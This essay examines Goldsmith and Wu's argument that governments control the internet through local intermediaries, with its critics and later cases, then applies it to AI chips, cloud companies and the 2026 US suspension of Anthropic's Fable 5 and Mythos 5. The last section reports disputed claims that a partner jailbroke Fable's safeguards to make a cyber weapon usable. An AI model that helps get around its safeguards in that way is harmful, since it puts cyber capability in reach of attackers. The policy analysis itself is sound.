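# Goldsmith and Wu on territorial control of the internet, and what their argument implies for AI sovereignty

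## What did Goldsmith and Wu argue, and how does a government control a global network?

In their book *Who Controls the Internet?: Illusions of a Borderless World* (2006), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith of Harvard and Tim Wu of Columbia argue that a government can regulate a global network effectively by coercing the people, firms and equipment within its own borders. This claim can be called the territorial control thesis, though Goldsmith and Wu don't use that name. According to Salons's review of the book, also titled *Who Controls the Internet?*, they also think that the internet is splitting along national lines and that this has virtues most people overlook.

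Goldsmith and Wu make their case through stories. In another review, *Enforcing Law Online*, Kerr (2007) counts nine, including a dispute over the domain name system, a libel suit and the rise of eBay. From these stories, Goldsmith and Wu conclude that physical coercion by governments "remains far more important than anyone expected" (p. 180).

### The borderless view

Some people had expected the opposite. In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a lyricist and cattle rancher from Wyoming, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He wrote, in lines that Kerr quotes, that governments "are not welcome" online and "have no sovereignty" there. Goldsmith and Wu compare Barlow to an explorer whose tales of a new country reflected his own assumptions more than the place itself.

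In the same year as Barlow's manifesto, Johnson and Post (1996) made the legal argument in *Law And Borders*, claiming that territorial law online was neither feasible nor legitimate.

They thought it infeasible because a message costs the same and travels as fast whatever the distance, and because an internet address need not correspond to a place. A machine with a ".uk" name can be anywhere. Officials could inspect only a tiny fraction of the traffic crossing their borders, and a determined user could reconfigure a connection to appear to live in another country.

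The argument about legitimacy started from the fact that a web page is available everywhere. If Minnesota may regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans can open it, then Singapore and Iraq may regulate every American site on the same ground. A site's owner would have to obey the laws of all these places at once, without fair notice of which rules apply. Johnson and Post proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, with screens and passwords as its border. Its users and system operators would write the rules, and states would defer to those rules unless they damaged the vital interests of people outside.

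### Goldsmith's reply and the mechanism

Goldsmith first answered this question in 1998, eight years before the book, in *Against Cyberanarchy*. He invented a Seattle company, Digitalbook.com, that sells digital books over the web, including *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. In his example, Singapore regards the novel as pornography and makes selling it a crime, and someone in Singapore buys a copy from an email address that doesn't show where they live. Sceptics like Johnson and Post would say that the company has unknowingly fallen under Singapore's law, as it might fall under any country's. They would also say that Singapore cannot stop the sale, because the company can always send the book from somewhere beyond Singapore's reach.

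Goldsmith noticed that these two complaints are hard to reconcile, and he addressed them separately. He answered the fear of too much law by distinguishing the law a country writes from the law it can enforce. Tobago could pass a statute that purports to bind the whole world. In practice, a state can enforce its law against people who have a presence or assets on its territory, people against whom a foreign court will enforce its judgment, and people whom another state will extradite. Other states rarely help, because countries have no general duty to enforce one another's judgments and extradition treaties usually require that the act be a crime in both places. So a Seattle bookseller with no office, staff or bank account in Singapore has little to fear from Singapore's law, while one with a branch there has a good deal to lose.

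That answer seems to imply that the sceptics are right on their other point, since most of the world's web publishers have no presence in Singapore. Goldsmith replied that a state can regulate a foreign source indirectly, through persons and property at home, and this argument became the core of the later book.

Singapore cannot punish the bookseller in Seattle, but it can put pressure on intermediaries, the firms that stand between the source of a service and its user. The book has to travel over an internet provider's lines, the buyer probably found it with a search engine, and a card company moved the money. Each of these firms is likely to have employees or property in Singapore. The government would order one of them to block the site, drop it from the search results or refuse the payment, and would threaten a penalty if it refused. The firm would comply, because it has a local business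 to protect and no great stake in one foreign bookseller. The buyer could still get the novel by a roundabout route that took more time or money or carried more risk. Kerr, summarising this part of the book, writes that users can work around such limits, "but most won't".

The book gives examples for each kind of firm. Saudi Arabia imposes filters on its internet providers (page 74). Google removed Nazi and hate sites from its French and German results (page 75). US officials ended online cigarette sales by threatening the card companies that handled the payments (page 76). Goldsmith pointed out that information can appear in a country only through hardware and software that are physically there, so a government can also regulate how they work. It can punish users too.

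By 1998, governments had already dealt with foreign broadcasts in the same way, though Goldsmith conceded that they had done so "with varying degrees of success".

### Yahoo in France

The book opens with a case in which a French judge tested the sceptics' factual claims. In February 2000 Marc Knobel, a Frenchman who had devoted his life to fighting neo-Nazism, found swastika armbands, SS daggers and replica Zyklon B canisters on yahoo.com's auction pages. Two years earlier he had threatened America Online with bad publicity over Nazi sites, and it had closed them. But Yahoo "shrugged its high-tech shoulders", Goldsmith and Wu write. In April Knobel sued Yahoo on behalf of LICRA, a French league against racism and antisemitism, and a union of Jewish students joined the suit.

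Goldsmith and Wu describe the French law as a ban on trafficking in Nazi goods. According to the United Nations crime office, UNODC, the law, Article R645-1 of the French Criminal Code, actually makes it an offence to wear or exhibit in public the emblems of organisations outlawed at Nuremberg or of people guilty of crimes against humanity. The judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, held that showing such objects on a screen in France was enough to break it. On 22 May 2000 he ordered Yahoo to make it impossible to access the auctions from France. Jerry Yang, Yahoo's co-founder, called the idea of filtering users by nationality "very naïve", according to a magazine extract of the book quoted in *The old-world internet*, a post on Nicholas Carr's blog, Rough Type.

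Yahoo's defence appears in the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), which Gomez issued on 20 November. The company argued that a French court had no jurisdiction over a site that addressed Americans from American servers under the protection of the First Amendment. It also argued that no technical means of obeying existed, and that if they did, their cost would put the company in jeopardy.

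Gomez had asked three experts, Ben Laurie, François Wallon and the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, about the technical plea. According to the French association of internet providers, a website could recognise about 79.4% of connections as French from their addresses, and the association's members served 87% of people who went online from home. Multiplying the two gives about 69%, and the experts estimated that a site could place 70% of French users from their addresses alone. Many of the rest were customers of AOL, whose addresses all seemed to be in Virginia, or used company networks or anonymising services. Laurie and Wallon suggested asking these people to declare their nationality, which they thought would bring the success rate close to 90%. Cerf disagreed. He wrote that users could lie, that many of them refused cookies, and that Yahoo would have to question customers all over the world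 because of one French order. At the hearing, however, he accepted the panel's estimates.

Gomez's most damaging point hardly depended on the experts. People who opened Yahoo's American auction site from France saw banner ads in French, so Yahoo was already locating its users for advertisers. If the method didn't work, Yahoo was misleading the companies that paid for the banners. Gomez added that Yahoo could check the delivery address of anything sold at auction. He gave Yahoo three months to comply and set a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day after that.

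Geo-identification estimates where a user is so that a service can apply different rules in different countries. The commercial services that Kerr describes send tracing packets towards a user's computer, note which large computers relay them, and check the results against a database. According to page 61 of the book, these services identify the user's country with 99% accuracy at best. Rough Type gives a similar figure for the trial itself, but the experts in Paris used a figure of 70%. Gomez was therefore willing to enforce a national rule with a tool that missed about 30% of the people he wanted to reach.

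The leading American judgment in the dispute, the Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), contains the view that a French fine was "extremely unlikely" to be enforced in California, because American courts do not collect penalties for foreign ones. But Yahoo had a subsidiary and assets in France, and according to the book (page 8), the prospect of losing them led the company to act. In January 2001, before the three months were up, Yahoo stopped allowing auctions of items associated with violent racist groups anywhere on yahoo.com, for users in every country.

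The court record is less clear-cut than the book's account. Yahoo told the American judges that it had changed its policy for its own reasons. That statement deserves some weight because it did not help Yahoo in the lawsuit, where the company was trying to show that the French orders had harmed it. But Yahoo had publicly refused to obey those orders, so it also had good reason not to admit that it had obeyed. It did not comply fully either, as an American district judge later found a copy of *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era stamps and coins still on sale. The French court never imposed a penalty. LICRA was satisfied with what Yahoo had done, but told the Ninth Circuit that it would return to the French court if the company resumed its old practices. The timing of the change favours Goldsmith and Wu's reading but does not prove it.

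More awkwardly for Goldsmith and Wu, Yahoo took the items down for everyone, although Gomez had ordered it only to keep French users out. Movius (2007), in a review also titled *Who Controls the Internet?*, objects that geo-identification did not enforce French law here. Yahoo bypassed the technology and complied with the strictest law it faced, which Movius takes to undermine Goldsmith and Wu's rejection of a "race to the bottom". American media groups had warned of this result in their brief to the appeals court, arguing that firms would have to cut their speech down to "the lowest common denominator" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Court throws out Yahoo case over French Web restrictions*, 2006).

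Goldsmith's earlier writing makes the objection sharper. A week after the November order, he wrote in *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*, a *Financial Times* column, that filtering "explodes" the argument that internet companies will bow to the most restrictive national law. Yahoo then more or less bowed to it. *Against Cyberanarchy* describes a precedent. In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute the online service CompuServe over pornographic discussion groups, and CompuServe blocked the groups for its customers worldwide because it could not block them for Germans only. Five years later Yahoo could filter by country, though imperfectly, but it seems to have found a single policy easier to run than two. Gomez had nudged it in that direction by remarking that a general ban on Nazi symbols would cost it very little.

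The Yahoo case is therefore good evidence that a state with a hold on a foreign company's local assets can change what the company does, but it gives little reason to think the change will stop at that state's borders. American collectors could no longer use an auction that was legal where they lived. Lawyers call this kind of effect, in which one country's rule affects people in other countries, a spillover. Goldsmith had never denied that spillovers happen. He considered them an ordinary consequence of doing business across borders, and pointed to a case in which the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers whose conduct was lawful in England.

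### Escaping the state's reach: Sealand, Gutnick and file sharing

If local assets expose a firm to coercion, the firm might try to keep none. In 1999 Ryan Lackey began installing servers on Sealand, a wartime gun tower in the North Sea, six miles from the English coast. Its occupant had declared it an independent principality. Lackey's company, HavenCo, offered space to pornographers, tax evaders, gambling sites and anyone else who wished to avoid governments. Goldsmith and Wu quote its promise that customers' data would be "physically secure against any legal action".

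HavenCo's data may have been out of governments' reach, but the business failed. One reason, as Kerr reports from pages 65 and 66, was that nobody would cooperate with companies based on Sealand. Gannon explains in *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway* that HavenCo's clients needed card companies to take their payments, telephone and satellite firms to carry their traffic, and internet providers to deliver it to customers. All of these partners had something to lose on land, where governments could still reach them.

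A government can reach a large publisher more easily, and Australia did so without going through an intermediary. In October 2000 Joseph Gutnick, an Australian mining billionaire, read an article on the *Wall Street Journal*'s website that linked him to a convicted money launderer. The server was in New Jersey, but about 1,700 Australians subscribed to the site, and Gutnick sued its owner, Dow Jones, under Australia's strict libel law. Dow Jones argued that an Australian court had no power over a computer in the United States. The High Court of Australia held that defamation happens where the reader downloads the text. Goldsmith and Wu report that Dow Jones settled for AU$180,000 in damages and AU$400,000 in legal fees, and printed a retraction. The ruling also left publishers exposed to the libel law of any country where they have readers and something to lose, which is a good part of what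 Johnson and Post had feared.

File sharing was a harder test, because some of its designers tried to avoid having any intermediary that a government could coerce. Napster, an early service, let users copy music from one another's computers but kept a central directory of the files, and the American recording industry sued it successfully. Later programs such as Kazaa and Grokster were less obvious targets, so the industry turned to the companies that distributed the software. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled in the Grokster case that a company that promotes its product for infringing copyright is liable for its users' infringement. Record companies also sued thousands of individual users.

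Kerr judges that the lawsuits "put a serious dent" in file sharing and cleared the way for Apple's iTunes, a legal shop that had become about as successful as the free networks. People with enough free time and technical skill went on copying music, but Goldsmith and Wu did not think this small group mattered much (page 123).

### China's firewall and imperfect control

China has applied the method on the largest scale, and to every link of the chain at once. Its internet users passed 100 million in 2005. According to the book (pages 87 to 97, as summarised by Kerr), a firewall on all international traffic blocks listed foreign addresses and domain names, using equipment from American firms such as Cisco. Inside the country, censors delete messages that contain forbidden words, and the police act against some of the people who post them. Goldsmith and Wu describe a fifteen-year-old, Wang,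 who posted a list of reasons to think politicians worse than prostitutes, and whose arrest the *People's Daily* reported as a warning to others. Foreign firms have cooperated. Soon after the French case, Yahoo agreed to filter material for the Chinese government as a condition of entering the market. Yang now explained that "we have to comply with local law", as Rough Type quotes him.

Some users still get past the firewall by disguising their addresses, and others avoid the filters by writing in code, using "cabbage" to mean democracy. Goldsmith and Wu answer that government controls "need not be perfect to be effective", a line Gannon quotes from page 103. Gannon compares the controls to a speed limit, which many drivers exceed by a little but few by a lot. Goldsmith and Wu argue that the aim in China is to put any democratic movement "at a major competitive disadvantage", and a filter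 that stops most people most of the time is enough to do that.

Goldsmith had made the general argument in 1998 that a rule works if it makes an activity burdensome enough to reduce it to a level the government can accept. When Greg Ross of *American Scientist Online* asked him in an interview about Cambridge researchers who claimed to have beaten China's firewall, he replied that the Chinese government can find any tool that ordinary Chinese users can.

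Movius is not persuaded, and thinks the people who evade the controls may be a crucial part of the story, since they show who gains power from the network. In 2007, Kerr thought it was too early to say whether China would succeed. Both doubts concern how much a few evaders can achieve, which surely depends on the purpose of the law. Singapore could tolerate some illicit copies of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but a single extortionist can ruin a company from abroad. When Ross asked how a bordered internet would cope with viruses and phishing, Goldsmith said only that such things "are hard for any institution to stop on a global basis".

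One of the book's stories shows how far a government may then have to go. Alexey Ivanov, a hacker in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, broke into the networks of American firms and demanded money to explain how he had done it. The FBI asked the Russian police for help, without success, so its agents set up a fictitious security company and invited Ivanov to the United States for a job interview. Goldsmith and Wu write that the agents recorded his passwords as he showed off his skills there, arrested him, and used the passwords to download the evidence from his computer in Russia.

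## Where is the argument weak, and how has it held up since 2006?

The FBI caught Ivanov only because he accepted an invitation to America, so his case is weak evidence that governments can catch hackers who stay at home. Reviewers of the book raised this problem with enforcement. Four years before the book appeared, David Post had raised a more basic doubt about whether jurisdiction rules made for letters and telephones suit a global network.

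### Post on scale and consent

Goldsmith argued in 1998 that online activity is "functionally identical" to cross-border dealings by mail, telephone or smoke signal. Modern international law lets a state regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Singapore may therefore apply its law to an online bookseller in Seattle, just as it may to one that sells by mail. Post (2002) called this view unexceptionalism in *Against “Against Cyberanarchy”*. He had written *Law And Borders* with David Johnson, and called himself "an unrepentant Exceptionalist", meaning someone who thinks online activity needs new principles.

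Post first attacked the idea that the law is settled. A century earlier, lawyers had thought it equally settled that a state could not regulate acts outside its territory, whatever their effects at home. New transport and communications, and companies that operated in many places at once, eroded that rule, as Goldsmith himself recounts. Post imagines two law professors talking in New York in about 1900. One is amazed that he can make a contract in San Francisco from a telegraph office, and expects the law to change. The other replies that a telegram is functionally identical to a letter, so California still has no power over people outside its borders. The second professor was wrong, and his argument has the same form as Goldsmith's.

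An online seller, unlike a letter-writer, can also send an offer to several million people at once, at almost no cost, and each of them can answer just as quickly and cheaply. Post grants that online and offline sales are alike for many purposes, such as how a bookseller invests its profits. He thinks they differ for jurisdiction because of scale, and illustrates this with a copyright case. In 1995 Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic, posted writings by the church's founder to an online discussion group through an internet provider called Netcom. Netcom's machines copied the posts automatically to pass them on. American copyright law makes people liable for copying even when they do it unknowingly, so Netcom seemed to have infringed, and so did every other server in the system. Judge Ronald Whyte refused to hold Netcom directly liable because he did not think a rule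 that condemned all of them was "workable".

Post expects the rule about local effects to break down in the same way. He imagines a map with a point of light for every event whose effects someone in Singapore feels. In 1450 nearly all the points would have been in and around Singapore, and in 1950 the country's outline would still have been visible. On a map of online events in 2002, the points would be all over the globe. If each affected state may regulate, every website owner faces dozens or perhaps hundreds of legal systems at once, having consented to almost none of them, and Post believes that governments get their just powers from consent. States did regulate some non-consenting outsiders before the internet, but he thinks this was workable only because it was rare.

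Goldsmith's distinction between writing a law and enforcing it answers much of this, since the burden falls mainly on companies like Dow Jones, which can afford lawyers in the countries where they have assets. The Netcom case may even help Goldsmith, because an ordinary American judge repaired the rule without needing a separate jurisdiction for cyberspace. But the distinction doesn't answer the point about consent, because a state that rarely punishes outsiders may still have no right to do so. Goldsmith defends that right by appealing to the settled practice that Post had questioned. Post could be correct about this without weakening the claim that governments *can* control the network, which is the claim the book's reviewers tested.

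### Kerr's four factors

Kerr agrees that law sometimes works online, but complains that Goldsmith and Wu give no general account of when it does. He offers one based on four factors.

Kerr first considers whom the law regulates. Businesses are easier to find than individuals and have money to lose. Ordinary people tend to give up at a modest obstacle, while committed offenders look for a way round it. He then considers how much compliance the law needs. Copyright law works if enough people buy music to make it worth producing, but Kerr thinks Chinese censorship fails if millions of people can get round it. Goldsmith and Wu, by contrast, thought the censors could tolerate many leaks.

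The third factor is which side is ahead technically. Copyright owners put digital locks on their works, users wrote programs to break the locks, and the owners then got Congress to ban the programs. Because such contests continue, Kerr thinks a law's success can be judged only for the near term. The last factor is how much money enforcement takes and how hard it is politically. A government can threaten more lawsuits with fairly little expense or political difficulty, while rebuilding the whole network, as China did, gets the most compliance but is extremely expensive and politically difficult.

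By these measures Goldsmith and Wu picked favourable cases. Yahoo, Dow Jones and Grokster are all companies, and the Grokster judgment was less than a year old when the book came out. Kerr sketches a rival book with the same title, made up of nine failures:

- Outsiders frequently attacked every connected computer, yet federal prosecutors charged only 94 people under the main computer crime statute in 2004.
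- Onel de Guzman released the "Love Bug" virus from the Philippines in 2000. It did billions of dollars of damage, and he never faced charges.
- About two-thirds of all email was spam.
- Viruses and other malicious software made up about 1% of email, and prosecutions were extremely rare.
- Sophisticated users shared child pornography through proxy servers with little fear of the police.
- Russian criminals hacked on a massive scale from the former Soviet Union.
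- Millions of Americans gambled online, which Kerr says every state prohibited, and about two thousand sites earned some $6 billion from it.
- File sharing remained very common despite the lawsuits.
- Anyone could send threats from an anonymous account that was hard to trace.

Goldsmith and Wu can fairly reply that they were attacking the belief that national law cannot work online at all, and that a few successes are enough to refute it. Kerr himself says their stories suit this purpose perfectly. Some of the failures he cites also fit the territorial control thesis better than they seem to. De Guzman was within the Philippines' borders, and the government lacked only a law against releasing a virus. Without one, it could neither prosecute him nor extradite him to the United States, so he went free.

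That does not help his victims, whose own governments had neither the offender nor an obvious intermediary to coerce. Online gambling is an even harder case for the book. Gamblers have to pay somehow, and American officials had already stopped online cigarette sales by threatening card companies. Since that method worked, the difference between the two cases presumably lay in how much effort officials were willing to make, which is Kerr's fourth factor.

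### Postel, Mueller and the domain name system

Another critic, Milton Mueller, thought the book dismissed governance without states too quickly. His best evidence comes from the domain name system, which turns names like google.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Goldsmith and Wu describe its history as a victory for the American government.

Jon Postel, a computer scientist, had managed the system since 1977 under a Defense Department contract. Goldsmith and Wu write that on 28 January 1998 he emailed the operators of eight of the internet's twelve name servers and asked them to treat his computer as the root, the master computer for the whole system, in place of the one the US government controlled. All eight complied, though one, Paul Vixie, arranged childcare in case the police arrested him. The internet kept running, but Postel could have split it into two networks.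 Ira Magaziner, a White House official, threatened to sue him and his employer, and Postel gave the root back. Kerr calls the episode ambiguous, since Postel only "may have tried" to seize control.

Later that year, a new non-profit called ICANN took over the system, following a Clinton administration plan to keep the internet out of governments' hands. The US government kept a contract that gave it power over ICANN, which other countries resented. Movius complains that the book glosses over bodies like ICANN, and quotes the book's claim that the fight over naming is "indisputably between national governments" (page 171).

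In *The New Cyber-Conservatism*, Mueller (2006) accused Goldsmith and Wu of "premature triumphalism" on behalf of the territorial nation-state. If the internet was a revolutionary force, he wrote, their book risked becoming "a manifesto for counterrevolution". In 2016 the American government gave up its control of ICANN, and Mueller built a fuller argument on that event.

He told the story to Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*. ICANN's board had isolated the critics whom users elected to it and then abolished the elections, so few people trusted ICANN and Washington kept its contract with it. At a United Nations telecommunications conference in 2012, other governments attacked the Americans for praising private governance while keeping a special power for themselves. Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance added to the pressure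 in 2013, although ICANN had no part in the surveillance. The Obama administration agreed to give up the contract if ICANN first made itself more accountable. Senator Ted Cruz led an effort in Congress to prevent this, but it failed. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, according to ICANN's announcement, *Stewardship of IANA Functions Transitions to Global Internet Community*, circulated by Jett (2016).

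Mueller admits that governments are still very powerful, but he thinks people who scoff at Barlow's declaration overlook that internet users created a new governing institution independent of states. The Internet Governance Project's *New book declaring independence in cyberspace* (2025), a summary of his book from the group he runs, adds that ICANN has insulated the naming system from geopolitical struggles. Ukraine tested this after Russia's invasion in 2022 by asking ICANN to revoke Russian domains such as .ru. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused, writing that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority", according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*.

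Goldsmith (2015) had conceded part of this before the handover, in *The Tricky Issue of Severing US “Control” Over ICANN*, an essay for the Hoover Institution. ICANN had rejected Saudi Arabia's objections to .gay and .islam and France's to .wine, and Goldsmith did not think American power explained those refusals. He thought other states put up with ICANN because a rival root would work much less well for its users. He even doubted that the United States could take the root away from ICANN. If Washington gave the contract to someone else, ICANN might persuade network operators to follow a master server in, say, Geneva. This contrasts sharply with the Postel chapter he wrote with Wu, in which one threat from the White House settled the matter.

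The same essay contains the best reply to Mueller. Around 2005, ICANN, a California corporation, tentatively approved .xxx, a domain for pornography. The American government threatened to use its contract with ICANN to override the decision, and the board backed down. The company that wanted the domain took ICANN to arbitration and won under California and international law, and the government accepted the result.

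The contract has ended, but American courts and Congress presumably still have power over a corporation in California. The government also gave up its role by choice. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that held the contract, described its departure as the final step in a commitment that three administrations had supported. Mueller himself doubts that private institutions can impose "hard forms of regulation". His evidence suggests that states will leave a technical service alone when they all need it to work, but not that private institutions could deal with fraud or libel.

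### Do people want a bordered internet?

Goldsmith and Wu welcome the borders they describe. They write that "on the whole decentralized rule by nation-states reflects what most people want" (page ix). They also point out that some online borders arose without any government's help. Dell and Cisco, for example, asked website visitors to choose a country. Microsoft planned to sell only an English version of Windows in Iceland, because there were just 500,000 Icelandic speakers and most Icelanders knew English. The Icelanders thought this would endanger their language, which had kept basically the same grammar and spelling for more than a thousand years.

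The auction site eBay wanted national law as well as national languages. When it was small, it relied on trust and informal ways of settling disputes. As it grew, it hired a full-time security staff of eight hundred, who worked closely with the police to fight fraud. It expanded into countries with working legal systems and stayed out of Russia, where people did not respect contracts and criminal justice had failed.

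Daniel Weitzner, who had worked for Barlow in the early 1990s, argues in *Law and Order in Cyberspace* that this defence of borders goes too far. He quotes Goldsmith and Wu's remark that no single law deserves "a kind of global constitutional status". He infers that they would have to give China's censorship laws effect online along with every other country's, and asks whether they are ready to throw out international norms of human rights. In his view, they offer a false choice between Barlow's anarchy and an internet dominated by states. Movius similarly objects that when national differences lead to restrictions of human rights, "these regulations should be questioned, not simply accepted".

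Goldsmith and Wu do spend a chapter on China's repression, and the words "on the whole" leave room for exceptions. One can also condemn a bad law while denying that any country's law should bind the world. But their Chinese examples undermine their appeal to what people want. One example is Liu Di, a 22-year-old psychology student who wrote satirical pieces on obscure websites, including an essay on how a security apparatus can hurt national security. The security police arrested her on her Beijing campus in November 2002. When a state arrests people for criticising it, nobody can infer what the public wants from its laws. The appeal to what people want works well for Iceland and fairly well for France, where voters can change the law, but hardly at all for China.

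Wu's later positions suggest that he too thinks some borders are better than others. Mueller told Hendrix that Wu had led the Biden administration's work on a declaration for the future of the internet. Mueller sums up the declaration as a free and open internet "but only with trusted countries". Wu's later support for a ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, "really shocked" Mueller.

### Goldsmith's view in 2018

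A Shepherd Express (Milwaukee) review of a later edition says that Goldsmith and Wu can show they were mostly right but are not happy with every development. Goldsmith gave a fuller assessment in *The Failure of Internet Freedom* (2018), which looks back on an American campaign for an internet that governments neither regulated nor censored. Magaziner, the official who had threatened Postel, called censorship "effectively impossible", and President Clinton said that China's attempt to censor the internet was like nailing Jell-O to the wall. The Obama administration spent at least $105 million on helping people abroad evade censors and on related programmes.

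Goldsmith judges that the campaign against censorship was close to collapse, which he explains with the book's argument about states' "brute coercive power" over local firms. China, with nearly 800 million internet users, was close to controlling the communications it cared about most. It had also produced Alibaba and Tencent, despite American warnings that censorship would hold back innovation. Protesters in the Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011 seemed to have the technical advantage, but Goldsmith thinks it lasted only while governments were incompetent or inattentive. He also cites a survey by the American organisation Freedom House, which found that global internet freedom fell in 2017 for the seventh consecutive year.

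Europe is a democratic example. Its regulators fined Google $2.7 billion for abusing its power in search and made search engines remove some damaging personal information on request. The European Union's new data protection law burdened American firms, and some of them were adopting its rules worldwide, even in the United States, which is another spillover like the one in the Yahoo case. These cases confirm that a large market gives a government power over foreign companies.

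Goldsmith thought too little regulation was doing harm in the United States. Firms that sell insecure software or protect their networks badly do not bear most of the cost of a break-in, so they spend too little on prevention. In 2016 Russian hackers used a simple phishing operation to steal Democratic Party emails, and the publication of those emails disrupted the presidential election. A government report in May 2018 found that the great majority of federal agencies were ill equipped to defend their networks. Goldsmith also blamed social media for sorting Americans into hostile camps, and described how "troll armies" drive people out of public debate.

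For security, he suggests legal liability, tax incentives or government standards, and perhaps government help in scanning internet traffic for attacks. He also thinks it worth exploring Wu's proposals to adjust free-speech law, for instance to stop officials from inciting online mobs, though he calls such changes "potentially very dangerous". Most of these remedies work through American firms, because the foreign attackers are out of reach. He also wants Washington to consider giving up some of its own operations in foreign networks in return for similar restraint from the Russians.

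## Which chokepoints give governments control over AI, and where do they fail?

Goldsmith's remedies for hacking relied on firms within the government's reach, and AI gives governments more such firms to work through. Somebody has to make the chips, house them in a data centre, train the model and deliver it to users through a website or an app. Any of these steps may depend on a chokepoint, which is a firm, place or component that an activity cannot easily do without. Whoever controls the chokepoint can restrict the activity. Much writing on AI treats chokepoints as Goldsmith and Wu treated intermediaries, usually without citing their book.

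### Chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should pay particular attention to compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the data centres that house them. Chips are physical objects, so people can't copy them the way they can copy data, algorithms and trained models.

They gave four reasons for thinking governments can control compute. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because suppliers can withhold chips. It is quantifiable, so officials can write rules that apply only above a set amount of computing power. Finally, very few firms make the essential parts. Only one, the Dutch company ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. This concentration helps governments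 as a group more than any one of them, since the United States needs Dutch help to control those machines.

Sastry and colleagues also listed ways such control could fail. Better algorithms let a developer do more with fewer chips, and some dangerous specialised models need little compute. Restrictions also give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain.

The United States has tested the idea on China since October 2022 with export controls, laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or persons without a licence. The research group Epoch AI has studied the results at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia using satellite images, which shows that large-scale compute is detectable.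 The campus is one of China's largest AI data centres, yet it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. They attribute the lag to chips, because China has plenty of electricity. Huawei makes fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and each is less powerful. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied the two differences and found that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

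These figures cover only what Huawei can make, and Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, cites a *South China Morning Post* report that puts this foreign capacity at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The rented chips never enter China, so nobody has exported them there.

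Chinese companies have two more sources of American help, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*. They use smuggled Nvidia chips, and they train their own models on the answers of American ones. Parekh reports that Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three sources at once in November 2026, and he puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. These moves leave Chinese developers increasingly reliant on Huawei, which is now central to the country's AI effort, according to a *New York Times* report he cites.

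The controls therefore seem to have held back China's production of compute considerably, and its models less. Despite a chip shortage of this size, Chinese models were only a few months behind American ones, partly because Chinese companies could use American technology without importing it legally. If November's measures hold, the next year should show how much that access helped.

### Cloud companies

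Many AI developers rent their compute from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that these companies act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks do when they check identities, keep records and stop illicit transfers. They gave cloud companies four roles:

- as securers, they would protect models from theft;
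- as record keepers, they would note who used how much compute;
- as verifiers, they would check who a customer is and, broadly, what the customer is running;
- as enforcers, they would cut off customers who break the rules.

Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could do much of this with information they already hold. Bills and basic technical data show how much compute a customer has used, and probably whether it was used to train a large model or to run a finished one. To find out what the model was trained on, a cloud company would have to look at its customer's code and data.

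American law came closest to requiring these roles in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, before those duties had taken effect. Heim and colleagues list obligations that already bind cloud companies, but these concern other matters, such as reporting child sexual abuse material and protecting personal data. Using cloud companies to oversee AI training remains largely a proposal, at least in the United States.

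Even a binding rule would have limits. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since customers could otherwise move to countries with laxer rules. Some AI developers also own their data centres or have close ties to the company that does. Amazon invests in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and supplies its compute. In June 2026 Amazon reportedly gave the government the evidence that led it to act against Anthropic.

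### Developers: the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that this included foreigners in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

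Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Yahoo and CompuServe had also cut off all their customers to satisfy one government, but their task was easier because they had to determine only where a user was, which geo-identification can estimate. The Commerce Department's order applied by citizenship, so it covered a Canadian visiting Chicago but not an American visiting Toronto.

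*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what prompted the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards (known as jailbreaking), which made a cyber weapon usable. He said the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair its faults. It said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic also said it had received only verbal evidence. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

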